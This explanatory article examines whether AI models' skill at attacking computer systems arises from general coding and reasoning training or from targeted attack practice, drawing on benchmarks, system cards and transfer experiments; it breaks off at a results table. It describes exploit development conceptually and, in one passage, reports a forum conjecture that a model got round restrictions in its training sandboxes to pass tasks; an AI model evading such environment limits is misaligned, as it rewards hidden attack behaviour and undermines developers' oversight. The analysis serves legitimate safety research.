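# Do dangerous skills arise from general training on code and reasoning?

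## How models are trained on checkable tasks, and what the question is

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set these numbers by training the model, and an important part of that training now consists of programming and mathematics exercises that a computer can mark. Models trained this way have become good at programming and also at breaking into computer systems. The question is whether a model learns to attack systems as a result of learning to program, or whether it has to practise attacks first. This question became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose exceptional skill at attacking systems the company attributed to general improvements. The answer matters to developers choosing what to train on, and to anyone who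 hopes that a careful choice would delay the arrival of dangerous skills.

### From reading to practice

Training begins with pretraining. The developer has the model predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, lists the training data in general terms: public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. At this stage the model is trained only to predict text, but predicting text about a subject well takes some knowledge of it. A pretrained model therefore knows programming languages and a fair amount of what people have written about computer security.

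Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that carries out tasks. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which papers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is the part of post-training that matters most for attack skill. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and an update to the model makes the behaviour that passed more likely. The task, the computer setting in which the model attempts it and the checker together make up a training environment. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 task generators, covering subjects from algebra to games. Its first design principle is that a program must be able to verify every answer without human judgement. The generators can produce a nearly unlimited supply of new problems, and a developer can raise the difficulty as the model improves.

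Coding environments follow the same pattern. In an invented example, a user reports that a calendar program crashes on opening an invitation with a very long title. The environment contains the source code from before the repair, the bug report, and an isolated computer where the model can read files and run commands. The model searches the code, reproduces the crash, and finds that the program copies the title into a 256-byte space without checking that it fits. The model adds the missing check and submits the change. The checker then runs tests the model has not seen, which check that this invitation now opens and that ordinary ones still do. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

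The update works by comparison. In GRPO, a widely used method and the one Stojanovski and colleagues chose, the model makes a whole group of attempts at the same task. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, then receives an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the passing attempts somewhat more probable and the steps in the failing ones somewhat less.

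If all eight attempts fail, no score differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. This training can therefore only build on something the model can already do occasionally. The reward also applies to the whole attempt, so no step is rewarded separately, such as reproducing the crash before changing the code. That habit grows stronger because it appears more often in attempts that pass, and it is useful in many tasks that don't involve calendars.

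### Where a skill can come from

Some of a model's skill at attacking computers may come from knowledge it gained in pretraining. The public internet holds textbooks on software flaws, working attack code and step-by-step solutions to security exercises. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that models may solve some exercises because the published answers were in their training data.

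Another possible source is transfer, where training on one kind of task makes a model better at another kind that the developer did not train. Stojanovski and colleagues found that a small model got better at algebra after training only on algorithmic puzzles. For attack skill to arise this way, training on jobs like the calendar repair would have to make a model better at jobs like breaking into the machine the calendar runs on.

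In targeted training, the developer picks tasks because they improve the skill in question. For example, SecurityBrief Asia reported that OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, which is one part of an attack. A skill that improves without being targeted is a by-product skill, whether it came from reading or by transfer.

These sources are hard to tell apart in a finished model because they interact. A model may learn about an attack technique in pretraining but be unable to use it until practice on long programming tasks teaches it to keep trying, read error messages and test its guesses. Watching the model carry out the attack will not reveal how much a few hundred security exercises added to its ability, or would have added if they had been part of its training.

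### Finding a flaw and using it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) divides attack skill into vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, and exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into behaviour the software's owner never authorised. An attacker who starts from nothing needs both. In the calendar program, discovery means noticing that nothing checks the length of the title. Exploit development means writing a title whose extra bytes land in exactly the right part of memory, so that the program starts running the attacker's instructions. Exploit development is often far harder, since modern systems contain defences meant to make an attempted takeover crash the program instead. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tests, noting that an input that triggers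 a bug proves that the bug is reachable, but not that an attacker could use it to do harm.

A program can check either stage, at least for flaws in how software handles memory. For discovery, tools such as AddressSanitizer report when a running program accesses memory it shouldn't. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that all 112 of an earlier model's bug reports on the Firefox browser were real, and they credit this kind of verification. A checker can also run the input that caused a crash on a repaired copy of the program. If the repaired copy doesn't crash, the model very probably hit the intended flaw.

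Tests of exploits usually check for success by hiding a secret that the model must retrieve. ExploitGym, a set of several hundred real vulnerabilities, places a freshly generated string where the model's ordinary permissions do not reach, so producing the string is good evidence of a successful break-in. A second model then judges whether the break-in used the intended flaw, so this part of the scoring is not purely mechanical. ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, divides the progression from a crash to full control into 16 separately checked steps. It replays the more advanced steps under several random arrangements of memory, so an exploit that relies on one fixed address fails. Anthropic's internal test on open-source software awards 0.2 for a memory crash and 1.0 for taking over the program's flow of execution, with three grades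 in between.

A checker that can score a model on an exam can also be used to reward it in training. Developers could therefore build attack environments much as they build bug-fixing ones, so abstaining, or leaving attack tasks out of a model's training, is a real choice. Checkers do have limits. One that detects crashes would miss a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices, and it often takes a person to decide whether a bug is serious. Carlini and colleagues sent their most severe findings to professional reviewers before passing them on to the software's maintainers.

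### What the tests measure

Much of the evidence on attack skill comes from two task formats. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a small system with a planted weakness. Success is unambiguous, and a collection of tasks can range from beginner to expert level. But each task tests a particular skill in isolation and gives the model an explicit goal, whereas a real intruder has to work out what is worth attacking. Scores also depend on the tools and instructions the tester supplies, which makes results from different developers hard to compare, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

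A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole chain of steps. Britain's AI Security Institute built one called "The Last Ones". In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute describes it as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that it would take human professionals 20 hours. Ranges come closer to a real intrusion, but they are still easier in important ways. In findings on Opus 5 that Anthropic reprinted, the institute explained that its ranges have no active defenders and give the model a starting point and an objective. They also record detections without acting on them, so the model isn't penalized for a noisy attack. Some of these gaps are closing. A later range adds anti-virus software on every machine, and CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular,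 has monitoring that responds and simulated employees who vary in how alert they are. A model that completes "The Last Ones" can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside, which is a serious ability but doesn't prove that it could take over a bank's network.

### Two questions

The question of where attack skill comes from is really two questions, and people often answer one when asked the other.

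The causal question is how good the same model would be at attack tasks if it had never been trained on them. Suppose two models have identical pretraining and identical practice on everything else, but only one is trained on attack tasks. The other model's score on those tasks measures the skill that arises as a by-product of other training, and the difference between the two scores measures what targeted training added. The comparison also has to specify how the developer uses the computing time that the attack tasks would have taken. Spending it on more ordinary coding practice would produce a stronger comparison model than leaving it idle, and is probably closer to what a company would do.

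The policy question is how much later a given level of dangerous skill would arrive if developers abstained from targeted training. Suppose that skill on some test rises by *g* points a month as a by-product of general training, and that targeted training adds a fixed Δ points on top. Abstaining then delays any given score by Δ/*g* months. If targeted training adds 20 points, the delay is 20 months when general progress is 1 point a month, and four months when it is 5 points a month. Real progress is not so regular, but the arithmetic shows why abstaining can delay a skill only briefly when general progress is fast, even if targeted training has a large causal effect. The delay also depends on who abstains, because one company's restraint does little to postpone a skill that its competitors are training on purpose.

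### What "not trained on cyber tasks" can mean

Much of the evidence on both questions rests on developers' statements about what they left out of training, and Anthropic's statements have varied. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the company "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". Anthropic described a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, as not optimised for cyber capabilities. It wrote in the Opus 5 system card that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally" avoided such training.

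Saying that nobody trained a model to have a capability describes only the developer's aim, and the training could still have included a fair number of security tasks for other reasons. Saying that such tasks were intentionally avoided is a stronger claim, because it describes what went into the training. Some secondary accounts changed these claims. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, strengthened the April sentence into a flat statement that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. SecurityWeek weakened the claim about Opus 5 by narrowing "cyber tasks" to offensive ones.

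Even the strong claim leaves room for a lot of training relevant to security. A promise about tasks need not cover pretraining text, which includes security manuals and published exploits. It is also unclear whether the promise covers the calendar bug. That bug, an unchecked copy into a fixed space, is a buffer overflow, one of the classic ways to break into a computer. A model that learns to find and repair such errors is practising something very close to vulnerability discovery, even if the environment is labelled "bug fixing". A developer could try to screen out every repair relevant to security, but the line would be hard to draw because so many ordinary software mistakes can also let an attacker in.

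Defensive work is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes its models' earlier skill at capture-the-flag tasks as a by-product of building generally useful assistants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the company assigned researchers to improve the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities, while avoiding advanced exploitation and malware. Finding vulnerabilities is also the first stage of an attack, so this was targeted training in a skill attackers use, though it was done for defensive reasons. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to repair them or from someone who wants to exploit them. The April wording about Mythos Preview would be consistent with such defensive training, but the July wording about Opus 5 seems to exclude it, unless "cyber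 tasks" meant only attacks.

Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another newsletter article, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. The model could also have learned some security skills from the synthetic data, if the earlier model that wrote it was good at security, even if no one set a security task in training.

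## Two accounts of where attack skill comes from

Outsiders cannot inspect the training of Claude Mythos Preview, so they have had to infer the source of its attack skill from what the model can do. The skill may have come with general progress in programming and reasoning (the by-product account) or mainly from practice on attacks (the targeted account). Both accounts are meant to explain the same large jump in results over only a few months.

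In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers still described Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues had given it flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page code, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The test setup lacked some of the browser's outer defences for both models. Anthropic's researchers also ran a five-level test on open-source software from about 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, a full takeover, on ten programs.

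### The by-product account

Carlini and colleagues explained these results as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Autonomy here means the ability to keep working on a long task without human help. They added that the same improvements had made the model better at both exploiting and patching flaws. This is plausible because fixing a hard bug and looking for a vulnerability involve much of the same work.

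| Step | Repairing a reported bug | Finding a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Follow the bug report to the relevant code | Pick out code that handles data from strangers |
| Reading | Compare what unfamiliar code should do with what it does | The same |
| Forming a hypothesis | Guess which mistake causes the reported crash | Guess which input the programmer failed to foresee |
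| Testing the guess | Reproduce the crash, using a debugger if necessary | Try to cause a crash, using the same tools |
| Persisting | Drop a wrong guess and try another | The same, usually after more wrong guesses |
| Finishing | Change the code and run the tests | Report the flaw with an input that triggers it |

The main difference is that the repairer starts from a symptom, while the hunter starts with nothing but the code.

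The researchers also needed little special equipment. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and ran Mythos Preview there in Claude Code, the tool Anthropic sells to ordinary programmers. A one-paragraph prompt asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code for possible bugs, ran the program to check them, and reported either a bug or that there was none. To save effort, the researchers first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Afterwards they had another copy of the model check whether each reported bug was real and important. This resembles normal software work, but it doesn't show how the model learned to do it, because a model that had practised thousands of attacks could also work from a one-paragraph prompt.

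Logic flaws, which let a program do something forbidden without crashing, are better evidence. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found several ways past the login of web applications, some of which gave a stranger administrator powers. To notice such a flaw, the model has to understand what a login is for, and repairing ordinary software takes the same kind of understanding. Crash detectors miss these flaws, so a developer would also find it harder to train a model on them in bulk, though it could still plant some in capture-the-flag exercises.

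Exploit development fits the account less obviously, since programmers rarely do it. Carlini and colleagues argue that writing exploits is mostly mechanical, because attackers combine well-known techniques and even human attackers seldom invent new ones. On this view, the model learned the techniques in pretraining, and general reasoning and persistence let it combine them. Reading certainly helped in some cases. When the researchers had the model exploit certain known flaws in Linux, it referred to published explanations of how to exploit them. But recall cannot explain every exploit. Cheng and colleagues quote an ExploitBench author who had discussed a plan of attack with another specialist and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, although nobody had published the technique for that flaw.

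Persistence may matter a good deal, because some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious, and a model can do tedious work quickly. Harder barriers still sometimes stopped Mythos Preview. It combined as many as four flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account, but several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no attack that worked over a network.

After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute wrote that if attack skill is emerging as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. All the leading developers are working on those general abilities, so if the by-product account is right, each new model would have more attack skill whether or not its developer wanted that. The statement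 Digital Watch reported is conditional, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* presented the by-product origin as the institute's own view of the trend. Tests of a finished model can't establish that origin.

GPT-5.5's early arrival is some indirect evidence that attack skill comes from general training. Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar attack skill, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A rival would be unlikely to match the skill so quickly if it depended on a secret programme of attack practice at one company. However, OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities, so GPT-5.5's skill may come partly from targeted training. The match was also less close than it first looked. Epoch AI points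 out that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

### The targeted account

On the targeted account, Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement training on attacks, and this training produced most of the jump in attack skill. This is a conjecture from outside Anthropic, made without inside information, and it conflicts with the company's statement. The case for it rests on how easy such training would have been and on the pattern of the model's gains.

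Attacks suit reinforcement learning unusually well. A program can check whether many of them succeeded, and practice material is nearly unlimited because anyone can download a huge variety of open-source software and run it on an isolated machine. Anthropic already had the equipment from training models on programming tasks. It also had some attack tasks, because it tests its models' attack skill as part of its safety work, and turning those tests into training environments would have taken comparatively little effort.

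The timing also fits, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. Suppose a model manages an exploit once in 100 attempts, which is probably a little better than Opus 4.6 did on Firefox. In training that compares groups of eight attempts, about 8% of the groups would contain at least one success (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08). That would be enough for learning to start slowly, and partial credit for lesser crashes would speed it up. General coding skill may therefore have had to reach a certain level before practice on attacks could work. If so, ordinary progress in coding is part of the targeted account too, because it made attack practice worthwhile.

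The other argument is based on how uneven the gains were. Pretraining a larger model tends to make it somewhat better at nearly everything, while a steep rise in one skill usually follows targeted work on that skill. Skill at competition mathematics and long programming tasks rose steeply after developers built training around them. Mythos Preview improved enormously at attacks, substantially at programming and by less in most other areas. Someone who had seen the earlier rises would suspect that Anthropic had also built training around attacks.

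Training on attacks would have been easy, but that is only weak evidence that it happened. A company that tests its models for dangerous attack skill also has an obvious reason not to teach it. Anthropic's statement counts against the conjecture too, although it is compatible with a weaker version. If security exercises had long been a small part of the company's standard training, Anthropic could honestly credit the jump to general improvements, because it had given attacks no more attention than before. Attack practice would then contribute to the skill without explaining its sudden rise. *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance to another explanation, that the model sometimes got round restrictions in its training environments to pass unrelated tasks, so training unintentionally rewarded some attack-like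 behaviour.

### How a spike can arise without special training

The argument from the spike assumes that steady general progress produces steady gains in each skill. That assumption fails when a task counts as done only if many steps all succeed. Suppose that an attack takes *n* steps, that the model succeeds at each with probability *p* independently of the others, and that a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps:

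- at 90% reliability per step, 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12
- at 98% reliability per step, 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The model is only 8 percentage points more reliable at each step, but it now completes the attack more than five times as often. On a three-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from 73% to 94%. Success rates would therefore spike on long attacks but not on short exercises, even though the underlying change was the same.

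Retrying can have an even larger effect. If a model that succeeds at 90% of steps notices each failure and gets one more independent try, it succeeds at 99% of steps (1 − 0.1²) and completes the 20-step attack 82% of the time. Practice on ordinary coding tasks rewards noticing a failure and trying something else.

Some of the results do look like a sudden jump, but how sudden depends heavily on what the test counts. The AI Security Institute found continued improvement by Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, but significant improvement on multi-step attacks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached 9.9 of the 16 stages on average, a bit more than double GPT-5.5's 4.4, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later version of the model. The difference is much larger if only complete exploits count. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took full control with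 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model run in the same way did so with any. They also tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, and scored them by the simulated money they stole. Mythos Preview took about 75% more than the next-best model.

Real attacks are less uniform than the formula assumes, however. The Decoder reports that on "The Last Ones", the British institute's 32-step range, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each completed about 22 steps on average and finished in two or three attempts out of ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at its first failure, models that finished that often would average about 15 to 18 steps. So the models probably found most steps easy and got stuck on a few hard ones well into the attack.

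Exploit development also has hard steps of this kind. Every model that Cheng and colleagues tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws. The next obstacle that separated the models was the V8 sandbox, which keeps a flaw in Chrome's web-page engine from reaching memory outside it. Only Mythos Preview could get past it reliably. The Firefox test shows a similar gap near the end of the task. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, got at least partial control in about 172 of 250 attempts but turned only 22 of those (13%) into full exploits, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Mythos Preview turned partial control into a full exploit in 181 of 210 cases (86%).

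That gap could still come from a small difference in reliability repeated over many steps. If an exploit took 20 steps, the two rates would correspond to about 90% and 99% reliability per step. But practice at exploit work could produce the same gap, and Anthropic has said that it avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A spike therefore doesn't prove that a model had targeted training, but the calculation doesn't rule it out.

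There is also some evidence that the jump went beyond attack skill. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview combines hundreds of tests, most of them internal, into one index of general ability. In the period leading up to the model, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the start of that period. If general ability was rising unusually fast, there is less need for a separate explanation of the rise in attack skill. The estimate is rough, because few of the tests were hard enough for Mythos Preview and a different choice of tests would change the result. The company attributes the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, but it has not described those advances publicly, and they could include new kinds of training environment.

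A direct comparison would show whether attack skill ran further ahead of its trend than general ability did. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Anthropic's index uses a different scale and different tests, so the two results cannot be compared directly. Attack skill did spike, but it is unclear how much of the spike remains after allowing for the general speed-up.

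### Finding flaws and exploiting them may have different origins

A mixed account is that finding vulnerabilities comes from general coding ability, while developing exploits needs either practice on attacks or a much larger model. This fits the comparison of steps above, since debugging and attacking are most alike until the flaw is found. A programmer then fixes it, while an attacker has to build a working exploit, which ordinary programming tasks almost never reward.

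Epoch AI's review supports this division. It found a clear jump in exploit development but an uncertain one in discovery, partly because earlier models were already so good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than searching a whole program for it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, which had already been heavily audited and scanned with AI tools. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but much of the rise may reflect more searching, since Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

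Anthropic reports a similar contrast in its own tests. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, up from 0.67 for Opus 4.6, while its successful Firefox exploits numbered 181, up from two for Opus 4.6.

Part of this contrast may come from the tests, because a model that already does well at finding flaws has little room to improve on an easy test. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that still left much room for higher scores. Discovery also improved a great deal where the researchers gave the models no hints, though exploit development seems to have improved more. On the 7,000 starting points in open-source software, Carlini and colleagues counted 595 crashes at the two lowest levels for Mythos Preview, against roughly 250 to 275 for each of the earlier models.

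The two skills also help each other. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. Practice on exploits might therefore improve discovery too, which would make the mixed account's division between the two skills less clear.

It is also unclear whether exploit development depends on practice on cyber tasks or on model size. Mythos Preview is probably much larger than the Opus models, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks Opus 5 can't chain exploits together as Mythos 5 can partly because Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks. This is a commentator's judgement, but it is specific enough to test.

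### Where the predictions differ

The accounts differ most clearly on how well a strong general model would perform if it had never practised attacks. If attack skill is a by-product of general training, the model should keep up with others of similar general ability at both finding and exploiting flaws. If the skill depends on targeted training, the model should fall behind at both. On the mixed account, it should keep up at finding flaws but fall behind at exploiting them, which is roughly what Anthropic reports for Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5.

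The two accounts also differ on what happens when a developer adds attack practice and changes nothing else. On the by-product account, the gain should be modest, because the model's general ability limits its attack skill. Supporters of the targeted account expect a large gain even in a fairly small model, since they think models have a lot of unused capacity that practice can bring out. They also expect the skill to spread quickly, because anyone who built good attack environments could bring an open model to about the level of Mythos Preview, probably within a year and without the computing power of a leading company. If the by-product account is right, open models will reach that level only when their general ability catches up.

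Comparing models from different companies offers another test. If attack skill is purely a by-product of general training, it should rise and fall with general ability, regardless of which company made the model. If targeted training matters a lot, models from developers that invest in attack practice should be better at attacks than their general ability would suggest, and models from developers that don't should be worse.

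The threshold explanation can be tested separately. If greater reliability at each step caused the spike, tests that give partial credit should show steadier progress over the same period, and scores on other long tasks should also jump as reliability improves. Practice on attacks would mainly improve the steps specific to attacks, so scores on unrelated long tasks would rise much less.

The by-product account also depends on skills transferring from programming to attacks. If this account is right, a model trained only to repair ordinary bugs should get better at finding vulnerabilities it has never practised on. If it gets better only at repairing bugs, the similarity between programming and attacking explains much less than it appears to. On the mixed account, the same training should help the model find flaws but do little to help it exploit them.

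## Experiments on whether training in one domain improves another

The by-product account depends on transfer between domains. Researchers test for transfer by training a model on one kind of task and comparing its scores on other kinds before and after. This comparison is much cleaner than any that outsiders can make with Claude Mythos Preview, because the researchers control the training. Most of the experiments so far cover mathematics, programming and puzzles, so they provide only indirect evidence about attack skill.

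### The first round, in 2025

Some of the early gains were large. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with about three billion parameters, on one category of puzzle at a time. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model stayed poor at games. Training on either algebra or games also lowered its score on a set of abstract pattern puzzles by about two points.

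A starting score of 0.8% is hard to interpret because a model can score near zero either by getting the geometry wrong or by writing the right answer in a form the checker doesn't recognise. The training gave a small extra reward for proper formatting, and a model that learns to format its answers may score better in every category. Part of the transfer may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

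Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found clearer limits. They took two larger Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained separate copies of each on 3,000 examples from one of six domains, and tested every copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training examples came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" mostly rose only when the model had trained on those tasks. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. The researchers suggest that pretraining text contains so much mathematics, code and science that reinforcement learning only has to bring out what the model already knows, whereas the other three domains require new skill. This is a hypothesis, because they did not vary the pretraining text.

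The simulation result fits poorly with the view that dangerous skills are a by-product of general training. Simulation here means predicting a program's output, or working out which input it received, without running it. People looking for vulnerabilities do this often, but practice at writing programs did little to improve it. A model with a debugger, however, can run the program instead.

Transfer also weakened as the tests got harder. Training in other domains readily improved scores on HumanEval, which asks for short functions, but helped much less on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The choice of tasks within a domain also mattered. Training the 7-billion-parameter model mostly on hard mathematics instead of a mixture raised its AIME score by 5.9 points but lowered its HumanEval score by 9.2 points.

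Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that mathematics training lowered the average coding score of two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base version had only been pretrained, while the instruct version had also been trained to follow instructions. After training on a broad set of mathematics problems, the base version rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP, another collection of short programming problems. Training on Countdown, an arithmetic game about reaching a target number, lowered the base version's average coding score far more, from 67.5% to 29.6%.

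Training on coding tasks raised the instruct version's scores on most other tests and lowered the base version's on most of them. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the instruct version went from 69.0% to 72.0% and the base version from 56.4% to 50.8%. The base version's answers suggest that its scores fell because it had picked up the rigid layout of the coding tasks, which made it hard for the scoring program to extract its answers to other questions. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it became worse at mathematics, and gains could also reflect changes in layout rather than ability.

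### Making better use of old knowledge

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether gains from training were superficial. The researchers trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 mathematics problems that included almost no programming, and its score on the HumanEval programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. They also sorted the model's mistakes on MATH500, a mathematics test. Before training, only 1.8% of its answers were well reasoned but in the wrong format. Most of the improvement on MATH500 came from a fall in reasoning errors, from 26.6% to 19.6%. The researchers did not sort the programming mistakes this way.

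The researchers got nearly the same gains without selecting any mathematics problems for training. They trained another copy of the model on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, with its replies scored by a separate model trained on human preferences. This copy reached 82.3% on HumanEval and 79.2% on MATH500, where the copy trained on mathematics reached 79.8%. Transfer from mathematics to conversation was much weaker. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, the win rate rose from 4% before training to 61% for the chat-trained copy and 30% for the mathematics-trained copy. Skills that a program can check improved under every kind of reinforcement learning the researchers tried, while conversation quality depended on the training tasks and how the replies were scored.

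If training a model to chat improves its programming about as much as training it on mathematics does, neither is likely to be adding much to the model's knowledge of programming. More likely, both make the model apply its existing knowledge more reliably.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide stronger evidence for this explanation in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, though they set out to study something else. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and turning questions into database queries. The trained model beat the original in nine of the twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain. Training on mathematics helped the other domains most and raised general-knowledge reasoning by 25.9 points. Mathematics was also the hardest domain to improve by training on the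 others, and training on database queries lowered it by 4.0 points.

These figures are guaranteed minimums, so they slightly understate the transfer. Suppose a model averages *R* on *m* problems, with *n* attempts at each and scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true average is at least

*R* − (1 + √(1/*n*)) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*)

With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts at each and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 2.4 points. One of the three pairings that fell short missed by only 0.3 points, so its ordinary score probably rose.

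To prove their guarantees, the researchers had to fit everything the model gained from training into fewer than 4,000 adjustable numbers, which they then compressed to between 3,400 and 8,000 bits. The compressed versions kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of models trained in a more usual way. Eight thousand bits is one kilobyte, enough for a long paragraph of text. That is far too little for a course in algebra or programming, but it can hold adjustments that help a model use what it learned in pretraining more reliably. A leading company's training runs are vastly longer and may well teach new things too.

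### From short questions to long tasks

Breaking into a computer is a long task, but most experiments so far involve short questions. Fewer experiments have tested agents, which are models that work through a task by running commands and reading the results, and the findings are less consistent.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in four simulated settings: an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a household and a science laboratory. In preliminary experiments, as the model improved in the setting it was trained in, it got worse in the others. How well training transferred depended heavily on the setting. Training on Sokoban carried over to the laboratory better than training in the household did, although household tasks look much more like laboratory work. Transfer correlated with how much information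 the model had to sort through and how far ahead it had to plan.

This finding weakens the argument that programming practice must help with attacks because debugging and attacking look alike. But it also implies that coding practice should carry over comparatively well, because a large software project contains a great deal of information and repairing it takes a lot of planning. *Connect the Dots* (2026) also reports preliminary gains between very different settings: after agent training on a grid puzzle, a model did better in an unfamiliar alchemy game and a simulated command-line terminal.

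Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, tested transfer between less similar domains in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a 122-billion-parameter model, on 363 office tasks such as spreadsheet work, calendar management and web research, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of 731 changes to real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

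The model also worked differently after the training. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It reread less of what it had already seen, and its changes added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. The office tasks had rewarded it for keeping track of a long job and checking the result, though they can't have taught it how those projects worked. However, before the reinforcement learning, the model had imitated 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have copied some of these habits. The experiment was also a single run, with no comparison model trained on the same amount of software work.

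### "A way of finishing work"

The most detailed experiment came from the same company in October 2026. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used only reinforcement learning, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. A thousand of the tasks required a change to a real software project, and the other 700 required a particular result in a command-line environment.

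For the software changes, the reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke an existing feature scored zero. Partial credit kept difficult tasks useful because the scores in a group could differ even when no attempt fully succeeded.

The trained model did better on all six of the tests the researchers ran:

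| Test | What it asks for | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
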